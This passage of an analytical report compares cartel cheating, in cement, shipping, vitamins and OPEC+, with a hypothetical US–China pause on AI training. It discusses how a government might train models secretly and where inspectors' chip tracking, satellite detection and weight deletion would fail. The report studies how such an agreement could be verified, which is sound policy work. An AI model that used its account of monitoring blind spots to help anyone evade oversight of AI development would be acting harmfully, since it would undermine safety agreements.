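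Firms that foresee a negotiation may compete for position before it begins. Asmat cites Nicolas de Roos's suggestion that members of the lysine cartel may have fought a price war in the 1990s to gain market share before a future agreement. Governments that expected a limit on AI training might similarly hurry to train larger models before it took effect.

If one of them cheated after signing, the other would face the same problem as the innocent firm. It could accept a new pause that left the cheating side ahead, or insist on catching up first, which would leave both sides above the original limit.

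## What real cartels show about capacity and cheating

Few cartels have left records detailed enough to test these models. The best evidence on capacity comes from cement, container shipping, vitamins and oil. These cartels restricted prices, sales or output but not capacity, so a member could usually add as much capacity as it liked without breaking any rule.

### Building for a bigger quota

Norway's cement producers formed a legal cartel in 1923, after their capacity had grown to almost twice domestic demand and set off a price war. Its members sold through a joint office, which decided how much cement to sell in Norway and gave each firm a share of those sales equal to its share of national capacity. The firms exported the rest of their output.

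Röller and Steen (2005), in *On the Workings of a Cartel*, studied the cartel's prices, production and exports from 1955 to 1968. Production rose by 150% in those years, but Norwegian consumption by only 50%. By 1968 the firms were exporting 828,000 tonnes a year, roughly the country's output in 1955, and were losing money on these exports once the cost of the plants is included.

Extra capacity could still pay for the firm that built it, because it brought a larger share of the profitable home market. Let P be the domestic price, R the world price, s the firm's share of capacity and h the fraction of all output sold at home. One more tonne of capacity then earns the firm

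R + (1 − s) × h × (P − R).

If three equal firms sell 60% of their output at home, another tonne earns a firm the world price plus 40% of the gap between the home and world prices. Firms keep building capacity until this revenue equals the cost of another tonne. Röller and Steen used this condition to estimate costs. Their estimates have a correlation of 0.96 with accounting data on wages, energy and materials, or 0.59 for year-to-year changes.

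The match does not prove that the quota rule caused firms to build capacity, since the estimates assume that it did. The timing is better evidence, because firms needed permission to expand while the state rationed imported equipment after the Second World War, and the surge began when the rationing ended in the mid-1950s. Over-optimism can't explain the surge, because one producer forecast in 1957 that Norway would use 1.35 million tonnes in 1967, and it used 1.358 million. Firms probably weren't building to keep out new competitors either, since producers elsewhere in Europe had the same reason to build but did so much later.

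Without this kind of timing, overcapacity in a cartelized industry would be weak evidence that the cartel caused it, because the overcapacity often comes before the cartel. Norway's cartel began with a glut, and Paha describes a peroxide case in which firms had built capacity for demand that never arrived. But Röller and Steen cite other cartels that based quotas on capacity and whose members then raced to build more, including German cement in the 1920s and 1930s and several Japanese industries in the 1950s and 1960s.

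Röller and Steen also estimated what would have changed in 1968 if a monopoly or ordinary competition had replaced the cartel. The figures are in millions of kroner, adjusted for inflation and rounded.

| Change from the cartel in 1968 | Producers | Norwegian consumers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger into a monopoly | +48 | −37 | +11 |
| Ordinary competition | −107 | +237 | +131 |

These numbers imply that the cartel's members kept about 69% of the extra profit a monopoly would have earned over competition. For 1955 to 1968 overall, the share was about 78%. In the earlier duopoly example, a quota rule of this kind left both firms worse off than if they had never agreed on a price. The cement firms did better, partly because they could recover some of their costs by exporting. But the losses were growing, and the firms merged in 1968, the year their last long-term agreement ran out.

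Oil producers are now arguing over a similar rule. OPEC+, which consists of the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries and allies such as Russia, sets output quotas for its 21 members. It hired a US consulting firm, DeGolyer and MacNaughton, to assess how much each could sustainably produce. The assessment took two years and is to form the basis of future quotas, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OPEC+ facing tricky talks on 2027 output, capacity targets* (2026).

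The members failed to agree on the results when they met on 29 November 2026. Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler (2026), in *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge*, report that the preliminary figure for Iraq was 4.9 million barrels a day. Iraq considers this too low and has warned it may leave if its quota does not rise. Kazakhstan also says its assessment is too low. OPEC+ plans to decide in June 2027, or earlier if market conditions permit. It blamed the delay on market "uncertainty", according to Al-Monitor's *OPEC+ puts off contentious production capacity decision* (2026).

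Enerdata's *OPEC+ maintains crude oil production targets for December 2026* (2026) reports that seven members, including Saudi Arabia, Russia and Iraq, had already agreed to keep their targets unchanged for December. Delegates told Astakhova and colleagues that current targets would continue through the first quarter of 2027, though the group's statement listed no quotas for that year.

In both known complaints, a country says its capacity was assessed too low, as the theory of capacity-based quotas predicts. The complaints don't show that either country has overbuilt or exaggerated its capacity, although *OPEC Takes An Indefinite Breather* (Johnston, 2026) calls the estimate Iraq wants unreasonably high. The war with Iran has largely closed the Strait of Hormuz, so 2026 is also a poor year for judging whether quotas restrain output.

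The dispute suggests that how an AI agreement set its limits would affect what governments tried to misreport. If each country's training limit were proportional to its stock of chips, governments would want inspectors to count every chip, perhaps including broken ones. They would want inspectors to miss some chips if the agreement capped the stock itself.

### Cartel profits and new ships

Shipping conferences were legal cartels that set common freight rates on a route and divided the cargo among their members. *Industry Dynamics with Cartels* covers the main transpacific, transatlantic and Asia–Europe routes, where the conferences weakened in 1980 and lost effective control of rates in 1984. Freight rates fell by about 49% over these two changes.

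Prices fell as the cartels ended, but costs, demand and the number of ships were changing too. To separate out the cartels' effect, *Industry Dynamics with Cartels* estimates a model in which carriers decide each year whether to enter, leave, stay as they are or build larger ships. It estimates that the conferences raised prices by $1,807 per standard container from 1973 to 1979 and $998 from 1980 to 1983, or between 30% and 70% of average rates. The resulting profits attracted new carriers and paid for large ships.

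In a simulation without shipping conferences from 1973 to 1983, customers gain 2–4% and carriers lose 17–27%, and the two changes almost cancel out. The larger benefit is that carriers spend less on entering the market and on building and running ships. With these costs included, removing the conferences raises total welfare by 2.7% in the transpacific market and 4.4% in Asia–Europe. The transatlantic gain is 64.3%, a large percentage mainly because welfare there was low to begin with.

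This supports the prediction that an agreement on price can speed up investment in anything the agreement doesn't cover. It is weaker evidence about quotas based on capacity, because the study assumes that the conferences shared cargo in proportion to capacity. When the simulations shift cargo shares towards larger carriers, the transatlantic market makes a costly switch to the largest ships, but in the other two markets smaller carriers hold less capacity and total costs fall. The calculations also stop in 1983, so they leave out anything the extra ships earned later.

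### Capacity outside the agreement

The vitamin cartels of the 1990s are a better test of whether the threat of retaliation holds members to an agreement. The Swiss drug company Roche and 20 other producers ran illegal cartels in 16 product categories. Six collapsed in 1994 or 1995, and the other ten lasted until prosecutors closed in on them in 1999.

*Measuring the Incentive to Collude* (Igami and Sugaya, 2021) describes how these cartels worked. Each cartel fixed its members' shares of world sales at their pre-cartel levels. Managers met every three months to compare their reported sales with government trade statistics. Each firm made a given vitamin in only one or two plants, usually in its home country, so the export figures helped identify which firms had sold too much.

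When Takeda, a Japanese producer, sold more vitamin C than the others would accept, the three European members threatened to leave the agreement unless it cut back. Takeda accepted a smaller allocation. Igami and Sugaya found nothing like a full-blown price war in any of these markets until a cartel ended for good, so they lacked the temporary price wars in Green and Porter's model. The firms had figures for each country's exports, so they had less need to infer cheating from prices.

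Igami and Sugaya used prices, output and Roche's internal cost data to estimate each cartel member's incentive to collude, which is the value of complying minus the value of cheating for three months and then facing ordinary competition forever. A cartel is stable only if this incentive is positive for every member. With an annual discount factor of 0.8, the incentive in vitamin C probably turned negative in 1995, the year that cartel collapsed. For vitamins A and E and beta carotene, it stayed clearly positive until 1999.

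The vitamin C cartel lost control of its market to producers in China. Chinese researchers had found a way to make the vitamin more cheaply and on a smaller scale. Chinese exports began to surge in 1992, and more than 20 Chinese firms had entered the market by 1995. The cartel was slow to understand what was happening and set its 1995 quotas as if these firms would stop growing. According to an article by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Igami and Sugaya concluded that slower growth in demand also hurt the cartel, and that it might have survived either problem alone.

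A fixed amount of outside supply doesn't make cheating more attractive in the duopoly with identical firms. It reduces the profits from complying, cheating and competing in the same proportion, so the required discount factor stays at 9/17. The result changes if the firms' costs differ. To illustrate with invented numbers how outsiders can then make cheating more attractive, suppose one firm produces at no cost and the other at 0.2 per unit. They choose the total output that would suit the low-cost firm and divide it two to one, as they would have divided the market under competition before outsiders arrived.

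| Outside supply | Low-cost firm's profit under the quota | Its profit under competition | Discount factor it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.167 | 0.160 | 0.51 |
| 0.05 | 0.150 | 0.147 | 0.64 |
| 0.10 | 0.135 | 0.134 | 0.91 |
| 0.12 | 0.129 | 0.130 | None is enough |

As outsiders take more of the market, the low-cost firm's quota stays the same, but the share of the remaining sales it would win by competing with its cartel partner grows. Eventually, it would earn more without the agreement. Igami and Sugaya found the same pattern in the vitamin C cartel. Roche, the largest producer with the lowest costs, had the least reason to cheat when the cartel began and the most by 1995.

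The estimates also suggest that the textbook thresholds understate how patient firms must be to sustain a cartel. Four identical firms that learned of cheating after three months would sustain full restraint at any annual discount factor above about 0.14. In Igami and Sugaya's model, the four vitamin C producers needed a factor of about 0.8 even in 1991. Unequal costs probably explain much of the difference, since the other three firms' costs were $3–5 per kilogram above Roche's, while the price ranged from $9 to $18.

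The match with the date of the collapse is less convincing than the comparison between products. Igami and Sugaya chose 0.8 partly because a lower value would make the cartel unstable almost from the start, while a higher one could keep it stable throughout. But the same value also correctly separates the cartel that failed from the three that lasted.

A US–China agreement on AI could face a similar problem if other countries or companies kept advancing. The vitamin case suggests that the side more confident of winning an open race might be the first to want to leave, especially if the agreement had fixed each side's share years earlier.

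A member can also leave an agreement and take its capacity with it. Sea-Land, a container line with a large fleet, left a transpacific conference in 1980 to set its own rates. The United Arab Emirates left OPEC and OPEC+ on 1 May 2026. It said it wanted to prioritize expanding its production capacity, according to Zawya's *UAE's post‑OPEC expansion push to lift oil output above 5mln bpd*. The International Energy Agency expects the UAE's output to exceed five million barrels a day in 2027. US government figures suggest that OPEC's share of world crude output could fall from 35% to 31% without the UAE, as Times of Oman's *Opec's global crude output share could fall from 35% to 31%* (2026) reports.

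The Emirates may have had reasons besides capacity for leaving OPEC. The Russian article *Объединенные Арабские Эмираты объявили о выходе из ОПЕК* (Внешнеэкономические связи, 2026) attributes the decision to their complaint that other Arab states had failed to protect them from Iranian attacks. Still, both the departure and Iraq's threat to leave fit Fershtman and Muller's point that capital improves a member's position outside an agreement. Neither country needed to hide anything. If an AI agreement allowed a country to build data centres but not to use them for large training runs, the country could leave with most of what it needed to catch up.

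### When the agreement ends

Excess cement capacity lasted for more than a decade after the Norwegian cartel ended. The merged company was the industry's only owner and had a strong incentive to close unwanted plants. It closed plants during the 1970s, but production and consumption came back into balance only in the early 1980s, according to LibreTexts' *Cartels and Deadweight Loss*.

Fagart and Boshoff's *Capacity Collusion and Overcharge Estimation* (2026) examines the opposite case, in which a cartel restricts capacity. For example, steel producers might close blast furnaces, or airlines might agree not to add seats. The article models firms that can only partly reverse their investments, and simulates prices before, during and after the cartel.

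CCLE, where both researchers work, summarises three effects. The ramp-up and the wind-down concern the cartel's beginning and end. The third, a "lingering effect", is the lasting change in an industry's course described earlier, which may never fade, depending on demand.

Fagart and Boshoff report errors of up to 40% in estimates of the overcharge. Suppose a cartel charged 130 when the competitive price would have been 100, so the true overcharge was 30. If capacity is still low after the cartel ends, the price might fall only to 112. Comparing the cartel's price with that one gives an overcharge of 18, which is 40% too low.

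The 40% comes from simulations, so it shows how large the error could be, not how large it usually is. An AI agreement would be hard to judge for the same reason. If a pause changed which companies survived or which methods researchers pursued, the pace of progress afterwards would be a poor guide to what would have happened without the pause.

### Which cartels leave records

Researchers usually learn about an illegal cartel because someone caught it. The US Department of Justice filed fewer than ten criminal cartel cases a year in the early 1970s and more than 90 in some years of the early 1980s. Asker and Nocke explain that these counts depend on the department's budget and policies, and include only cartels that prosecutors discovered and could build a case against. The counts therefore leave out cartels that hid well or ended quietly.

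Some researchers look for hidden cartels directly. Asker and Nocke describe a study by Kawai and Nakabayashi of Japanese government construction contracts awarded between 2003 and 2006. When no bid met the government's secret maximum price, the same firms bid again, usually half an hour later. The lowest bidder in the first round was almost always the lowest in the second, but the second- and third-lowest bidders often swapped places. This suggests the bidders had already chosen the winner. Tests like this can reveal collusion that no one has prosecuted, but bids contain no information about secret investment.

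Legal cartels avoid part of the problem. Several countries kept public registers of cartels from about 1950 to the early 1990s, and *Norwegian Cartels* (Steen and Østerud, 2020) describes these registers as a new source of research data. Legal cartels also resemble an AI agreement more closely than illegal ones do, since both can operate in the open. But firms with a joint sales office and shared records have few chances to cheat in secret. Röller and Steen think detecting and deterring cheating probably played little part in the Norwegian cartel.

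The vitamin cases are unusual because they include cartels that failed as well as cartels that lasted. Most samples favor long-lived cartels, which are easier to find and study. This probably makes restraint look easier than it is, because an industry whose members could gain a lot from a secret plant might never form a cartel, or its cartel might collapse quickly.

### Looking for a secret plant

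None of the four main cases documents a member that secretly built capacity, was found out and then kept the advantage.

| Case | Legal status | What members agreed to limit | What is known about capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian cement | Legal | Domestic sales | Members built openly to gain larger quotas |
| Container shipping | Legal | Freight rates and shares of cargo | An industry yearbook listed each carrier's ships |
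| Vitamins | Illegal | Sales | Members already had room to expand output; outsiders built more |
| OPEC+ | Agreement between governments | Crude oil output | Members dispute an outside assessment |

Cheating on sales is better documented. *The Discontent Cartel Member and Cartel Collapse* studies an illegal German cement cartel that ran from 1991 to 2002. The paper uses detailed price data to reconstruct how one member, Readymix, broke the agreement, how the others responded and how the cartel then collapsed. Such data can expose extra sales, but not a plant whose output hasn't reached the market.

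The closest thing to evidence that cartel members secretly built capacity comes from the memory-chip cartel, where Asmat found only indirect signs of cheating. In the vitamin cartels, BASF built a new plant while the cartels were running, but it told Roche, its main rival. The plant was for astaxanthin, a pigment that only Roche produced, and the two companies discussed a "controlled entry". They never carried out the plan because the plant did not open until 1999.

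The lack of secret plants in these records is only weak evidence that secret building is rare. Suppose one cartel in five had a secret plant, and outsiders found out about half of those plants. Four cartels picked at random would then show no sign of one about 66% of the time. The real cases are even weaker evidence, because members of the legal cartels could build openly and the vitamin producers didn't need new plants to cheat.

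Physical size may be another reason. By the late 1960s, Norway's newest cement kilns were several hundred metres long, so a rival could hardly have overlooked one. The permanent-plant example assumed that a firm could hide such a project for years, and these cases don't confirm that for heavy industry. They do support the example's other main assumption, that capacity outlasts the agreement under which firms built it.

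Rivals may still disagree about how much a visible plant can produce. Experts working for lawyers in the vitamins litigation had figures for each firm's "nameplate" capacity but left them out of their analysis because the figures depended on assumptions about work schedules. OPEC+ members are still disputing their capacity figures after a two-year outside review. Inspectors checking compliance with an AI agreement could have the same trouble even with a complete list of data centres, because they would also have to work out how much training each one could do.

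## How closely a trained model resembles a built plant

A firm's secret plant makes the extra output while the firm is cheating, and the firm still owns the plant after its rivals respond. In AI, separate assets fill these two roles. Chips carry out the training, and the cheating side then keeps the trained model and the knowledge of how to make another.

The table matches the main quantities in the cartel models to their closest equivalents in an AI agreement. Every match is an inference, because the models describe firms selling goods.

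| Cartel models | AI agreement | Quality of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Profit from joint restraint | Less shared danger, minus the benefits each side gives up | Weak, because there is no agreed way to measure it |
| Productive capacity | Chips and data centres | Good |
| Lasting advantage from cheating | Capability stock | Good on permanence, uncertain on size |
| Detection lag (T) | Time to discover secret training and respond | Good |
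| Depreciation | Progress by rivals | Partial, because a pause stops it |
| Punishment phase | A return to open training | Partial, because it may endanger both sides |
| Discount factor (δ) | Weight a government gives to later years | Weak |

### Chips as spare capacity

The chips that run existing AI systems during a pause could also train a new one, so they resemble the idle plants that let firms both cheat and retaliate. They would also let a government respond faster, since it would only have to reassign them before starting to train.

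Organisations other than the leading AI developers use much of this capacity. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's operating AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories at Google and Meta together probably used less than half.

Capacity is also unequal. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the real American edge over China is having about nine times as much AI computing power, not a few months' lead in research. In the earlier example of price competition, the firm with more capacity was harder to deter. If the same logic applies here, China's threat to resume training would deter the United States less than the American threat would deter China.

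Chips also limit how fast capability can grow. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45.

A country with the same labour as its rival but a ninth of the computing power would progress at about 37% of the rival's speed. So inspectors who can't see the research could still slow it by controlling the chips.

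A trained model also needs chips to run. If a cheating government kept its weights but lost most of its chips, it could run far fewer copies. This makes restraint easier than the permanent-plant example suggests, provided inspectors still control the chips after a breach.

### What remains after discovery

A model's weights are a file. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest using strong security to stop weights from leaving a data centre. If that security was in place before training began, inspectors could have some confidence that deleting the weights there removed every copy. After a secret run, inspectors would have to prove that no copy existed elsewhere. If there were 20 hidden copies and inspectors had a 95% chance of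 finding each one, they would have only a 36% chance of finding them all.

Methods are even harder to remove. They include the model's design, its training settings and the knowledge of which experiments failed. The most valuable parts may fit in a few pages of notes. Inspectors could confiscate the notes but could not confirm that a method was gone.

Some kinds of training data are easier to replace than others. A developer could collect most ordinary text again, so deleting it would achieve little. Tasks for reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model improves by trial and error, are harder to replace. So is the secret model's own output, which a developer can use to train a new model. This technique, known as distillation, could restore part of the lost capability even if every copy of the weights was gone. Inspectors could watch a government delete the data it had declared, but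 they could not rule out other copies.

Staff keep what they have learned. Inspectors could check where researchers work, as some proposals for AI agreements suggest. The knowledge would then fade slowly as people forgot details or retired, much like the "organizational forgetting" in Fudenberg and Yamamoto's example.

The compliant side therefore cannot force any of the four back to its earlier level and be sure it has succeeded. In this respect a capability stock is more permanent than a plant, because inspectors could watch a plant being demolished.

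### How a pause protects a secret lead

A plant wears out whether or not its owner's rivals keep to an agreement, but a trained model's weights lose value only when someone else builds a model that is as good or better. This happens quickly in an open race. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that several leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, were at release roughly two to six months behind the best publicly available proprietary models.

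The gap depends on the measure. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind by Raschka's measure when its developer released the weights in November 2026. It was about six months behind on Epoch AI's index, according to a reply on Abu Baker's (2026) forum page, *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*. Barry finds a similar gap in hacking and other cybersecurity skills in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the Chinese lag could be up to nine months.

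These figures measure how long a particular model stays ahead, but a country's lead can last much longer if it keeps improving its models. They also show that a follower falls further behind each day it doesn't improve. Kimi was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, 29 days after the release of its weights, so the gap had grown by 29 days, to 93.

The advantage from a secretly trained model lasts longer the more fully everyone else complies with a pause. Suppose the compliant side would need six months of training to match the model. In an open race, the advantage would last six months. If the compliant side instead made no progress for three years before discovering the model, the advantage would last three and a half years.

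The earlier example of a temporary advantage assumed that it starts to fade only when the innocent firm responds. The example fits AI if the compliant side responds by training again. If that side instead imposed sanctions or accepted a new pause, the advantage might not fade at all, and full restraint would then be as hard to sustain as with a permanent plant.

Catching up with a secret model could also take longer than the gaps between public models suggest. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer ask what the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, talent and data from what those developers get from the United States, for example through distillation, smuggled chips or espionage. The compliant side can't distil a model it has no access to, so it might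 have to rely mostly on its own work.

### What inspectors can see

Cartel members can watch prices and sales, but a government that trains a model in secret doesn't need to sell anything. Inspectors therefore have to watch what goes into training, mainly chips, electricity, buildings and people.

Scher and Thiergart would track chips rather than rely on finding secret data centres. Developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites, while few companies can make advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory those chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could follow new chips from the factories that make them.

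Existing chips are a harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million most advanced AI chips to an owner. The facilities it identified held only 15% of the total, partly because it looked only for large facilities. Hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and training uses 40% of that, a 10-megawatt site would take about nine and a half months to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and about a month for 10²⁵.

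Runs of this size now matter, since Anthropic used less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were ahead of all earlier models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish thinks a regulatory threshold at that level would miss some capable models, and that the company now favours a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

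The threshold would have to keep falling. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to reach today would take 10²⁵ in about 15 months. But their estimates range from no improvement to fiftyfold, and some of the models behind these estimates used unusually large amounts of computing power, which may make later progress look faster. A pause that restricted research would probably slow the decline.

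Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail as the necessary computing power shrinks. In the forum discussion *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), one participant inferred from Anthropic's figures that covert projects are easier than pause advocates had assumed, so a pause could not last as long. Another replied that this depends on how much computing power the most dangerous capabilities require, and that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

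Measuring the models themselves would help only with those inspectors can test. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that developers set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before later stages of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied that this measure does not account for reinforcement learning. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. A developer could therefore stay within a limit on loss and still improve its model.

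Watching the general pace of AI progress is less reliable. When Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling of that pace, their method usually detected it within two to three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that contained none. A secret model would affect public test results only if its owner used it to improve publicly released models.

Inspection can also spread the knowledge that an agreement is meant to contain. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. The lysine producers could exchange sales figures without teaching each other how to make lysine, but a government that let in foreign inspectors might reveal how to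 train a better model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* nevertheless describes a plan to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams.

Political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe describe a related obstacle in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). Civilian and military AI often work in the same way, so monitoring would intrude on both economic and military secrets. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies to enforce standards that make military systems recognisable. This cartel would not restrict training, so it would not face the problem of secret capability gains.

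Inspectors would probably have better evidence about large, declared sites than a cartel has about its members' plants, but worse evidence about small, hidden sites. Interviews and whistleblowers could provide some of the missing evidence, since a secret project still needs staff.

### How much spreads to the other side

Ho and colleagues find that several leading developers are probably only a few months apart. This could be because methods spread quickly, or because well-funded laboratories make similar discoveries at about the same time.

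Even a widely known idea can take longer to produce results at one company than at another. In a 2026 comment on the forum page *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Anthropic's acceleration may have come from the same advance that sped up OpenAI about a year earlier, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Others attribute it to AI systems that help with research.

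A leaked method is also worth less to a country with few chips. Davidson (2026) notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, switching from an older design to the transformer, the design behind modern language models, was worth about a sixfold increase in computing power in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and a 28-fold increase at 10¹⁷. The estimated gain is about 91-fold at the scale where researchers introduced the transformer in 2017.

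In Nocke's model, strong spillovers undermined restraint because the injured firm got much of the benefit without investing. A leaked training method, by contrast, brings little benefit until someone pays for a training run, so it lowers the cost of responding but doesn't replace the response. In the earlier research example, the innocent firm gained only 0.0044 per period by responding when nothing leaked. If a leak cut the cost of its own programme by 30% and had no other effect, it would gain 0.0164 per period. Its threat to respond would be more credible, and the cheat would be no better off.

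By this reasoning, leaks of methods make restraint easier. Leaks of finished weights are closer to Nocke's case, because the compliant side could use a stolen model without training its own. The figures from 2025 and 2026 probably overstate how much of either kind of leak to expect from a secret government programme. They come from companies that publish research, sell access to their models and hire each other's staff, and a secret programme would do less of all three.

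### Where the comparison breaks down

A decisive lead in AI might end the rivalry, just as bankruptcy can end a rivalry between firms. Suppose a firm that cheats in the original duopoly has some chance of taking over the whole market when its rival responds, and otherwise faces ordinary competition. Even extremely patient firms can sustain full restraint only if that chance is at most 10%. With a discount factor of δ = 0.95 and a lag of ten periods, the limit is about 2.5%.

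The possibility of a decisive lead therefore makes restraint much harder, but one may not be achievable. James Fearon, writing in the same collection as Vaynman and Volpe, argues that even very advanced AI would leave nuclear powers vulnerable to each other. If so, a government that fell behind would still have some leverage. Karl Mueller argues in another essay that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, so leaders who wrongly believe a decisive lead is possible could be as tempted to pursue it as if it were.

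Trained models can also help build their successors, which a cement plant can't do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, though that doesn't mean progress is eight times as fast. METR attributes 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI, while Tadepalli puts the share below 50% because the company also used more computing power for experiments. On either estimate, a secret lead could grow after discovery instead of fading, which makes restraint harder.

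A government that trains an unsafe AI system may harm itself, whereas a firm that secretly expands harms mainly its rivals. In the permanent-plant example with a lag of ten periods, cheating raises the firm's profit by about 3%, so a 3% chance of losing everything would be enough to deter it. But the danger from the AI system also weakens the threat of retaliation, because a compliant government that resumed training would take the same risk. Governments may also underestimate the danger. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection, warns that competition already leads developers to cut corners on safety.

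Restraint is easier with only two main parties, as it is in cartels. This benefit could shrink, because as the computing power needed to train dangerous systems falls, more countries and companies will be able to train them. A company might also break the agreement without its government's knowledge, and the other side could find it hard to tell whether the government knew.

Unlike firms that only maximise profit, many governments also care about their position relative to a rival. If each firm in the duopoly counts a unit of its rival's profit as a loss of half a unit to itself, the required δ rises from 0.53 to 0.61. If it counts as a loss of 0.9 units, the required δ is 0.85. If it counts as a loss of a full unit, restraint is impossible, because neither firm gets anything from an outcome that benefits both equally.

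Other differences between governments and firms could help. A government may accept large losses to punish a broken treaty where a firm in its position would give in, which makes its threats more believable. Some leaders may also keep an agreement because they think breaking it would be wrong or would damage their country's reputation. But their successors may disagree, and an AI agreement might have to last through several changes of leadership.

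## A solved model of an AI pause with secret advances

Gan's study of a US–China pause is the closest published counterpart to the cartel models. It replaces the secret plant with a secret training programme and calculates how long the other government has to respond. Both countries agree to stop improving their most capable systems while continuing safety research. When the pause begins, one country (the follower) is six months behind the other (the leader).

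### How fast the follower catches up

The model measures capability on an index. At 0, AI systems can automate machine-learning engineering, and at 1 they surpass human scientists in every field. The leader stops at 0 and the follower at about −0.058. At full speed, the leader would need 18 months to get from 0 to 1.

A follower that secretly resumes work advances in two ways. It does its own research, and it learns from what the leader has already discovered, which Gan calls diffusion. Let f be the follower's capability, F the leader's, and t the number of months since the pause began. The follower's progress per month is

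0.0016 × 2^(t/12) × 10^f + 0.106 × (F − f).

The first term is the follower's own research. The follower's computing power doubles every six months, but quadrupling it only doubles the pace of research, so this term doubles every year. It also grows with f, because better models help with research. The second term is diffusion, which closes 10.6% of the remaining gap each month.

At the start of the pause, diffusion advances the follower by 0.0062 a month and its own research advances it by 0.0014. Diffusion fades as the gap closes, so when the follower catches up after 12 months, it is advancing by only 0.0032 a month, all from its own research. This is why a six-month lead takes a year to close. Both durations are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the follower's initial research speed and the diffusion rate to match them.

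The gap stays constant while both sides comply, but their hardware keeps growing. If the follower started its own research after 24 months, that research would begin at 0.0057 a month, four times as fast as at the start, and diffusion would still add 0.0062. The follower could then catch up in 5.74 months. This is like a cartel whose members never break their quotas but double their idle capacity every six months.

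### Four outcomes and the price of monitoring

Each government either pauses or advances. The table shows what it earns, before paying for any monitoring.

| | The other country pauses | The other country advances |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 2.5 (cooperation, C) | 0.6 (waiting, S) |
| Advance | 3.2 (breakout, B) | 1.0 (race, R) |

Gan writes the breakout payoff as T, but this report uses B to avoid confusion with the detection lag. The four numbers come from the following assumptions. A country values survival at 1 and strategic control at 4, and it expects half of that control if both countries pause or both race. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from the payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Cooperation is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5, and a breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8, or 3.2.

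As in the duopoly, both sides prefer mutual restraint to a race, but each would do better still by advancing alone.

Inspectors discover a secret advance at an average rate of m per month. The response window, w, is the time in which a discovery still helps. If they find the programme within the window, the other country restarts its own and both earn R. The chance that they find nothing in that time is e^(−mw), so a government complies if

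C ≥ e^(−mw) × B + (1 − e^(−mw)) × R.

This simplifies to m ≥ ξ/w, where

ξ = ln((B − R)/(C − R)).

ξ measures how tempting a breakout is. With these payoffs, it is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. A shorter window requires more monitoring to offset the same temptation.

Monitoring at rate m costs each country ηm. Neither will pay more than it gains from cooperating rather than racing, which is C − R, or 1.5. An agreement can therefore hold only if

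ξ/w ≤ m ≤ (C − R)/η.

Gan sets η at 27, so neither country will pay for more than 0.0556 findings a month. The shortest workable window is 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. The follower's window equals its catch-up time if the leader can restart immediately. Gan assumes that the leader's window, which applies when the leader cheats, is 12 months.

| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Findings per month needed to deter a breakout | Payoff from cooperating, after paying for monitoring |
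|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

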